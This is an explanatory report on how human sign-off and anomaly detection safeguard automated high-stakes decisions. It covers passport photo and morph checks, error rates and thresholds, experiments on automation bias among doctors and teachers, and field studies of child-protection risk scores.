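# Human Approval and Anomaly Detection as Safeguards for Automated High-Stakes Decisions

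## What are human approval and anomaly detection meant to prevent?

Organisations use human approval and anomaly detection to safeguard automated decisions with serious consequences, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether an insurer pays a claim, whether a child-protection team opens an investigation, or whether a government issues a passport. These decisions rely heavily on a model, which is software that turns information about a case into a prediction or recommendation. Human approval, or sign-off, requires a person, called the reviewer, to accept or reject the model's output before it takes effect. An anomaly detector is software that scores how suspicious an input is and flags inputs that score above a set level. The term also covers detectors that learn from examples of known manipulations.

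Human approval is meant to stop wrong outputs, whatever their cause. Anomaly detection has the narrower purpose of stopping manipulated inputs, which are photos, scans, documents or sensor readings that someone has altered to change a decision.

### One passport application

An adult renewing a British passport online first uploads a photo. Software checks its size, contrast and focus, the position of the eyes and the tilt of the head, and displays a warning if it finds a fault. Under HM Passport Office's *Photo standards (accessible)* (2026), the applicant can dismiss the warning and submit the same photo with an explanation.

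The model then produces its output. According to HM Passport Office's *Confirming identity checks* (2026), the system compares the new photo with the one on the applicant's passport record and with photos on a watchlist, and creates a task if a person needs to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which are easy to confuse. For the passport, the prediction is that two photos show the same person, the recommendation is to let the application proceed, the decision is to grant the passport, and the execution is to print and post it.

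A human should sign off on a model's recommendation before it is carried out. The Passport Office's reviewers, called examiners, check documents and records, and can ask for more evidence or call the applicant to an interview. They then either process the application or refer it for investigation. An examiner's decision to reject or change the model's output is called an override. Once the passport has been mailed, correcting a mistake means recovering a genuine document from someone who may be unwilling to return it.

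*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises agencies on morphs, which are photographs that blend two or more faces so that several people can pass as the subject. If a passport carries a morph of two people, both can travel on it, because a border officer sees a resemblance to either person and face recognition software computes a high enough similarity score for either. Since a morph can get past both the officer and the software, separate software should check for morphs earlier, when the photo enters the system. When that software flags a photo, a person still has to find out whether the flag is right, by looking for traces around the eyes, nostrils and lips, reading the data stored with the image file, or comparing the photo with older ones of the same applicant.

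How much a reviewer can catch depends first on what the software sends for review, though, and many applications never reach an examiner. The Home Office's *Passport Transformation Programme Accounting Officer Assessment* (2024) describes "a significant proportion" of the assessment of adult renewals as fully automated. According to the Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*, a tool processes routine adult renewals there and passes an application to an officer if any condition is not met. Only an officer can refuse an application, but an impostor's renewal may be approved without an officer seeing it. Even when a British examiner handles an application, HM Passport Office instructs examiners to check the photo against the standards only if the system has created a photo task, with a few exceptions such as a face mask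 or a photo that plainly shows somebody else.

### Manipulated, unusual and misread inputs

Software can have trouble telling a manipulated photo, such as a morph, from a genuine but unusual one. British examiners may accept a photo of a blind applicant with closed eyes, for example, or of an applicant wearing a long-term eye patch or a religious head covering. Ngan and Grother point out that a lower than normal similarity score between two photos may indicate a morph, but that ten years of ageing, an injury, plastic surgery or a poor selfie will also lower the score.

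Model errors on ordinary inputs are a separate problem. The news site DIGIT reported that the British passport photo checker rejected a photo of Joshua Bada, a dark-skinned man, because it classified his lips as an open mouth. The photo was unaltered and ordinary, so even a perfect morph detector would have correctly passed it, and the error would have remained. A human had to correct it, either the applicant, by dismissing the warning, or an examiner afterwards. Applicants may hesitate to dismiss the warning because the website tells them that a substandard photo could cause problems.

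The boundaries between these categories are unclear. HM Passport Office lets applicants edit shadows out of the background and adjust brightness and contrast, but it rejects photos in which they have removed blemishes or altered the hairline, even though most people who make those changes presumably want to look better rather than commit fraud. A fraudster can also submit an unedited photo of a brother or sister. Because this deception involves no image manipulation, a detector that searches for signs of editing will miss it, and the face comparison or an attentive examiner has to catch it.

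### Three forms of human oversight

Sign-off is one of three ways of involving people that AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* sets out. A person may approve each decision before anyone acts on it ("human in the loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("human on the loop"), or shape and evaluate its use over time ("human in command"). In a passport office, the examiner has the first role. A manager who watches automatic approvals and can halt them would have the second, and an audit team that re-examines a sample of last year's passports would have the third.

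In practice, they differ mostly in timing. The safety driver in Uber's self-driving test car had the monitoring role in March 2018, when the car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on a phone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a study by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses the case to show that a person with the power to intervene may be unable to do so. The study also raises concerns about reviewing samples afterward, because the decisions have already taken effect and errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. However, reviewing decisions as a whole can reveal patterns that no examiner would see one file at a time, such as a photo checker failing dark-skinned applicants more often than others.

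The phrase "human in the loop" is often used loosely. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI, takes it to mean generally no more than some degree of direct human involvement. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, warns that many people who use the phrase never define which loop they mean. The Canadian system shows why this matters, because it has a human in the loop for every refusal but not for every renewal.

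### Four outcomes and two error rates

Any check that sorts cases into suspicious and acceptable has four possible outcomes. Suppose that 10,000 passport photos arrive and that 100 of them are manipulated. The base rate, the share of all inputs that are manipulated, is then 1%. (This is an invented figure. Ngan and Grother describe the true prevalence of morphs as unknown.) A detector might sort the photos like this:

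| | Manipulated photos | Genuine photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 80 (correct flags) | 198 (false alarms) | 278 |
| Detector passes | 20 (misses) | 9,702 (correct passes) | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that the detector wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 278, and depends on the base rate of manipulated inputs as well as both of these rates.

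Both error rates are needed to describe a detector, because a single accuracy figure can be misleading. The detector in the table sorts 97.8% of the photos correctly. A detector that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate but miss every manipulated photo.

The same table works for a reviewer, with wrong outputs in place of manipulated photos and overrides in place of flags. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is an override of a correct output. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong.

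False alarms are fairly easy to count because somebody investigates each flag, but misses are harder. A passport office that has issued a passport with a morphed photo will usually not know it, and the cases on record were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work. One way to measure misses is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewer catches.

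### The threshold

A detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. With a higher threshold, the detector in the table might flag only 99 genuine photos, a false-alarm rate of 1%, but miss 40 of the 100 manipulated ones. With a lower threshold, it might miss only 10 manipulated photos but flag 990 genuine ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The trade-off arises because the scores overlap. A good morph that its maker has retouched, printed and scanned can score lower than a genuine photo taken in bad light. Wherever the threshold is set, some genuine photos will score above it or some manipulated ones below it, and usually both. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, an agency needs a better detector or better photos, such as ones its own staff take in person.

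The right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In one scenario from Ngan and Grother, a passport agency sets the threshold high enough that its review team can handle the day's false alarms. If the 10,000 photos in the table were one day's work and the team could investigate 300 of them, it could handle the 278 flags at the original threshold but not the 1,080 at the low one. In another scenario, people enrol remotely, and a flag sends the applicant to a staffed office to finish in person. Because a false alarm then only means a trip, the agency can favour security and accept more of them.

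### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists, including experienced ones, read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Under-reliance is the opposite fault, rejecting or discounting a model's output when it is right. If an examiner sees the face matcher fail a few times and then starts referring sound matches for investigation, this delays honest applicants and leaves less time for doubtful files.

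Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without a review that could have changed the decision. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the United Kingdom, requires human review to be "more than a token gesture". Rubber-stamping differs from automation bias, in which a reviewer may examine a case closely and still defer to the machine.

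A high rate of agreement does not prove either fault. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The tool may be good, or the officers may have stopped judging for themselves, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

For the purposes of these safeguards, a decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm, is hard to reverse, and leaves the person affected with little chance of a successful appeal. All three appear among the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which guides additions to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The article also includes dependence on the outcome and imbalances of power, and it does not allow an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights to be treated as easily reversible.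 The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* grades government decisions on four levels, from effects that are "reversible and brief" to those that are "irreversible and perpetual", and requires a human to make the final decision at the higher levels. Speed also matters because an appeal can succeed too late to help, as when a traveller wins one after the funeral they were trying to attend. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks whether people can effectively reverse or mitigate the impact within a certain timeframe.

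Appeals correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, since nobody contests a passport that he obtained with a morphed photo. Preventing wrongful approvals therefore depends almost entirely on the checks made before the passport is issued.

Human sign-off can also lower a system's official impact rating. The Government of Canada rates its passport face recognition as having little to no effect on applicants' rights because the system does not itself decide whether to issue or refuse a document. That reasoning is sound if officers actually examine the cases that reach them. But EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated. The low rating then depends on a review that is not taking place.

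## How often do experts catch a wrong recommendation in controlled experiments?

To measure how often professionals catch errors, researchers usually give them a set of cases in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong, then count how often they accept the wrong ones. Catch rates vary widely between experiments, but in most of them the professionals accept at least half of the wrong recommendations.

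### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which EDPS cites, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions, a training set, were all correct. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 (30%) wrong.

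The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was deliberately wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. That group had only five members, against 11 in each of the others, so its results are the least certain.

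The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, but the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared either with reading without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. It is therefore unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have misjudged unaided. The strict scoring also counted radiologists as mistaken if they rejected the false category but picked a different wrong one, although doing so at work would at least have stopped the model's output. The true catch rate was therefore probably somewhat higher than the accuracy figures.

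In another mammography experiment, researchers tracked where readers looked when AI software had failed to mark some cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader finds, fell from 71% to 39% in those cases. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that at least some of them barely examined that part of the image, rather than studying the cancer and then deferring to the software.

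In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) removed one weakness of the 2023 design by making two versions of every case. Twenty radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The estimate was sound in one version and false in the other. Each resident saw only one version of each case, and about half of the estimates they saw were wrong. Because the same cases appeared with good and bad advice, harder cases cannot explain the difference in results between the two.

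Residents early in their training recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was false. For malignant cases, their rate fell from 92% to 48%. The rate for advanced residents, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain why the residents, though still in training, resisted bad advice so much better than radiologists with 15 years of experience. The residents read written reports that already described the lump, so they did not have to find or interpret anything on an image. The false estimates also differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who knew what the description implied could see that they did not fit. Experience seems to protect reviewers in both experiments, but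 how much depends on how plainly the evidence contradicts the machine's advice.

### Wrong advice, or wrong advice from a machine?

Diagnosing a patient from a written case history requires more open-ended reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

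Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those exposed to errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

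These averages understate the harm of each false recommendation, because half of the exposed group's cases came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well as the comparison group on those three cases, they must have put the right diagnosis first only about 62% of the time on the three with falsified advice. That is still better than most of the radiologists did, perhaps because some of the physicians never looked at the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same researchers, tests behavioural nudges against the problem.

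Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the 2025 trial may show the effect of wrong information from any source rather than automation bias. A confident, well-written but wrong diagnosis might mislead a doctor whoever wrote it. Their objection concerns the comparison group, which received correct advice from the same model. No participants received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook, and none worked without advice.

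Anyone designing a review needs to know whether people defer more to machines than to other people. If they do, reviewers need to learn how much to distrust the machine. If a wrong answer misleads them equally whatever its source, warnings about AI will achieve little, and the problem is that reviewers see an answer before they have worked out their own.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a wrong grade. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an algorithm had, while keeping the grade itself the same. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version,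 the student had one answer right and deserved a 2. The proposed grade was therefore always wrong by three points, and teachers could check it against the marked answers.

The teachers then entered the grade they thought fair, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

- **Harsh error:** teachers ended up 1.38 points off on average when the grade supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.58 points off when it supposedly came from an algorithm. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance under the colleague's label. The unadjusted difference is smaller, about 14%.
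- **Lenient error:** the averages were 1.93 points off with a colleague's label and 1.81 with an algorithm's. This difference was not statistically significant.

The result supports much of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument. When a harsh proposed grade was attributed to a colleague rather than an algorithm, nearly half of its three-point error remained in the teachers' grades. Attributing it to an algorithm added only a fraction of a point to the remaining error, and only when the error went against the student. Even the larger effect should be read with some caution, because no group of teachers graded the exercise without a proposed grade, and part of the remaining error may reflect how strict or generous teachers are.

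The result for lenient grades is also uncertain, because its confidence interval, about −0.63 to 0.41 points, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them, so the asymmetry is probably real, at least for grading.

It is less clear why teachers defer more to a harsh algorithm. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to perceived competence, reasoning that a strict grader looks capable. But the teachers gave their ratings after the grading, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, even in the harsh version. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these subgroup estimates overlap with those for the other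 teachers, but they give reason to doubt that an organisation can solve the problem by choosing its most technically confident staff as reviewers.

### Doubting an error without overriding it

Reviewers can doubt a recommendation and still accept it. The experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded doubt and action separately. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first round they worked alone. In the second they saw an AI judge's score and reasons for every rating, said how much they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers warned them that "the assistant can be wrong" but did not mention that they had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away. The analysis covers 26 such errors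 among 120 scores.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores. Larger errors were easier to catch, with experts catching 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%), which loosely resembles the Greek teachers' greater tolerance of harsh algorithmic grades.

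The experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound score. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revised ratings on planted errors moved towards the false score.

The experts had settled on their ratings before seeing the AI's score, so leaving a rating alone was often the right response. In sign-off, the reviewer usually has not recorded a judgement of her own, and the model's output takes effect unless she objects. Her doubt therefore has no effect unless she overrides the model. The experiment also suggests that an organisation counting only changed decisions would miss much of the doubt among its staff.

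Reviewers may not know enough to catch some errors. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they worked alone, and one reported not knowing enough to judge. The AI judge flagged the mistake. This panel would have been unlikely to catch it if the AI had made the same mistake.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study closer to ordinary sign-off, in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 fictitious patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of 748 (50%). They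 rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16.5%).

The study had no group that worked without AI, and its participants came from a commercial online panel that did not verify their professions. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. If all 50 were for wrong recommendations, participants actively rejected only 43% of the wrong recommendations.

Reviewers can miss errors more easily when editing a text than when making a yes-or-no choice. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%, and 35% to 45% of the faulty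 drafts were sent unedited. In the remaining failures, the physicians edited the draft but left the error in, which is in a way more troubling. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the 20 sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

### Rejecting good advice

Participants rejected 10% of sound outputs in Dong and colleagues' study and 16.5% in Choudhury and colleagues'. In other experiments, such under-reliance did more damage than misplaced trust.

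Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera. The endoscopists watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can develop into cancer, and judged whether each showed cancer or its precursors. They did this with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Laboratory examination of tissue had established the right answers. The system was wrong in about 15% of the decisions, and these errors were its own rather than planted by the researchers.

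The paper's counts allow a comparison between each endoscopist's verdict without the AI and the same person's verdict with it:

| Endoscopist's verdict | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI, right with it | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong without AI, right with it | 86 | 5 |
| Right without AI, wrong with it | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong without AI, wrong with it | 154 | 79 |
| Total | 880 | 154 |

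Help from the AI raised the endoscopists' share of correct verdicts from 69% to 74%. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have reached 85%.

Most of the shortfall comes from correct advice that the endoscopists did not take. In 240 cases the endoscopist's unaided verdict was wrong and the AI was right, and the endoscopist remained wrong in 154 of them (64%). In 70 cases the unaided verdict was right and the AI was wrong, and the endoscopist gave up the right answer in 20 of them (29%). The endoscopists reached a wrong verdict against correct advice 165 times in total. Roser and colleagues report this as 16% of all decisions, and it is 19% of the decisions in which the AI was right.

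The researchers attributed these refusals to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement. In interviews, though, the endoscopists often could say only that the AI's answer "did not feel right". The way the software displayed its findings may also have contributed. The AI's mark had usually stayed steadily on the screen when endoscopists corrected a mistake, but it often flickered when they switched to a wrong answer. Discounting a flickering mark is sensible, even if it sometimes leads to the wrong result.

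An older trial shows a similar gap between a model and the doctors who used it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected the model's advice, but they may also have put their questions to it poorly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, identified the problem more directly, finding that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

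The same person can show both under-reliance and automation bias on the same day. The endoscopists rejected good advice and followed bad advice because they had trouble telling the two apart. Urging reviewers to be more sceptical would probably help them catch more wrong recommendations, but they would also reject more correct ones, much as lowering a detector's threshold produces more false alarms.

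### From vignettes to daily work

Controlled experiments are good at showing cause, because when researchers randomly vary the advice given on the same case, any difference in the answers must come from the advice or chance. They are much less good at estimating how many errors a particular office will miss. Sánchez classes the evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors' performance as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because it comes from single studies or from designs with gaps such as a missing comparison group.

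The experiments differ from normal work most obviously in their share of wrong recommendations, which was 22% in the experiment with patient messages, 30% in the mammography experiment, 52% in the pilot study with nurses and 100% in the grading experiment. Researchers choose high shares because studying rare errors would require an enormous number of cases. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* illustrates the difficulty. Its auditors checked 50 notes drafted by AI and found six omissions and one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the drafts removed the invented statement, and the least experienced one left it in. That is encouraging, but one error is far too few to estimate a catch rate.

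There is surprisingly little evidence that people become suspicious after meeting many errors. If they did, experiments would overstate how much reviewers catch when errors are rare. Participants in the pilot study learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and lost points for wrong decisions, yet their trust fell by only about 0.03 per case on the seven-point scale. In two experiments by Viñas and colleagues, an AI system classified fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment or not, although the results showed no difference between the two groups. DHInsights reports that doctors kept believing the classification, even when the treatment did not work at all, and were no better than lay people at noticing the error.

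When a smaller share of recommendations is wrong, an override is also less likely to be justified. Suppose reviewers in an office matched the pilot study's catch rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 16.5%, but only 5% of 1,000 recommendations were wrong. They would stop 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations and reject about 157 of the 950 correct ones. Only about one in seven overrides would be justified, compared with about three in four in the pilot study.

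Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video, and the Greek teachers had every answer marked for them. A real model tends to fail on difficult cases, which are often difficult for people too. In the endoscopy data, for example, endoscopists working without AI were wrong in 27% of the cases that the AI judged correctly, but in 55% of the cases that it got wrong.

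In other ways, reviewers at work have an advantage over participants in these experiments. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and she is accountable for the result. Participants in a vignette study can do little more than read, and not much depends on their answers. The teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. However, the doctor may have less time because other patients are waiting. The experiments also didn't include inputs that someone had tampered with, so they cannot show whether the same reviewers would notice a falsified scan.

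An experiment that deliberately gives people wrong advice also cannot show whether they do better or worse overall with AI, because the researchers decide how often the AI fails. When 30% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment works out at about 62%. If only 3% were wrong and their reactions to good and bad suggestions stayed the same, it would be 78%. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Radiologists can therefore be badly misled by individual wrong suggestions and still find more cancers with AI than without it.

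## When has human review improved decisions in working agencies?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from child protection, because several American counties have let researchers study staff who use risk scores on real reports of abuse and neglect. In one county, a software fault displayed wrong scores, and staff resisted many of them. In another, a randomised trial found signs that fewer children came to harm when staff could consult a score. Two other field studies found that scores changed few decisions. At Sweden's employment service, caseworkers who departed from an algorithm's advice seem to have done worse than the algorithm would have alone.

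### What the staff decide and what the score predicts

When a teacher or nurse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports suspected abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the report, which usually means nobody visits. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the tool separately predicts, for every child in the report, whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether someone will report the child again. Staff see only the highest of the resulting scores.

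If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which draws on observations of the staff at work, describes a larger role for supervisors. In its account, the worker gathers information, makes a recommendation and runs the tool, and a supervisor who sees the same score makes the final decision on every report.

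This is a looser form of approval than the sign-off in a passport office, because a risk score is not a decision. Staff can reasonably screen out a high-scoring family if the new allegation is trivial, so departing from the score does not always correct an error. The mandatory label comes closest to an output that a person must accept or reject.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

After the launch, Allegheny County discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the recorded values. Parts of a family's history therefore dropped out of the calculation. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017, excluding reports that the law required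 the county to investigate.

Workers screened in 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given it by mistake. They rejected the other 43% of the mistaken labels, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that these were good choices, since the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated in the same score range.

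The workers could do this because the fault had changed the score without changing the records. They had heard the allegation themselves and could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. Participants in the laboratory experiments, who often accepted at least half of the wrong recommendations, usually had no second source to check.

In a longer paper also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova qualified the result. They could partly predict the size of an error from the features of the case, so the errors were not random. If the fault mostly lowered the scores of families in serious trouble, workers might have screened in those families because of the allegation, without suspecting the score. The longer analysis still shows that workers did not simply follow the score, but it cannot show how often they noticed an error.

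The longer paper also reports less favourable results for wrong mandatory labels, though there were only 41 such cases. Workers appeared to screen them in more often than similar reports without a label, and the resulting investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. Neither difference met the researchers' strict test of statistical significance, but together they are weak evidence of automation bias. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the 2020 paper compared wrong labels with all labels, while the longer paper compared them with no label. Workers may still be influenced by wrong labels even if they resist them more than right ones.

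The fault is therefore fairly good evidence that informed staff can find serious cases that a model has underrated, but much weaker evidence that they can dismiss the model's false alarms.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five people screen reports each weekday morning. About 170 workers took part over 17 months, and the analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A similar tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The risk ranged from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. The tool used past records but not the new allegation.

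The researchers randomised whether the software displayed a household's score, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. After someone had read the report aloud, a team member checked the software for a score, and the team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases in which it was available.

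Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which include children whom no investigator visited. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046).

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, and none of the six was statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level. The trial found no clear change in removals or repeat reports, although it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. One check supports the main result. When teams tried to look up a score and found it temporarily unavailable, the children fared about the same as those in the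 group without scores.

The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by investigating more families or more of those with high scores. Children they screened out with the help of a score later had less harm on the index than children screened out without one. Investigators, who did not receive the scores, recorded injuries in about 11% of the children they visited after a team referred them using a score, compared with 6% of those referred without one.

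In their notes, teams with a score wrote more often about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score may have helped by saving staff the effort of piecing together a long history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

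### Separating the people from the algorithm

People made the decisions in both groups of the trial, and the groups differed only in their access to the score. The comparison therefore measures what the algorithm added to human judgement. It can't show whether human review improved on the algorithm, because that would have required a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, and the law did not allow that.

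Grimon and Mills estimated the missing result instead. They ranked the children in the group without scores by the score that staff had not seen, and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%, about the same share as the real teams. They then had to work out what would have happened to each child:

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff investigated** | Use the real outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
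| **Staff did not investigate** | Take the real outcome and subtract an assumed benefit from a visit | Use the real outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the algorithm, because some of those children probably did benefit from a visit. Even so, estimated harm was slightly lower when staff decided with the scores than when the algorithm decided alone, unless a visit was assumed to have an implausibly large benefit. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The claim in the paper's abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than this estimate supports.

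The researchers also asked whether the county should have made investigation compulsory for the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff had screened out, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when teams did not have access to the score, and 0.1 above it when they did. Teams with access to the scores had apparently already found most of the children a compulsory rule would have protected.

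### Why scores changed little elsewhere

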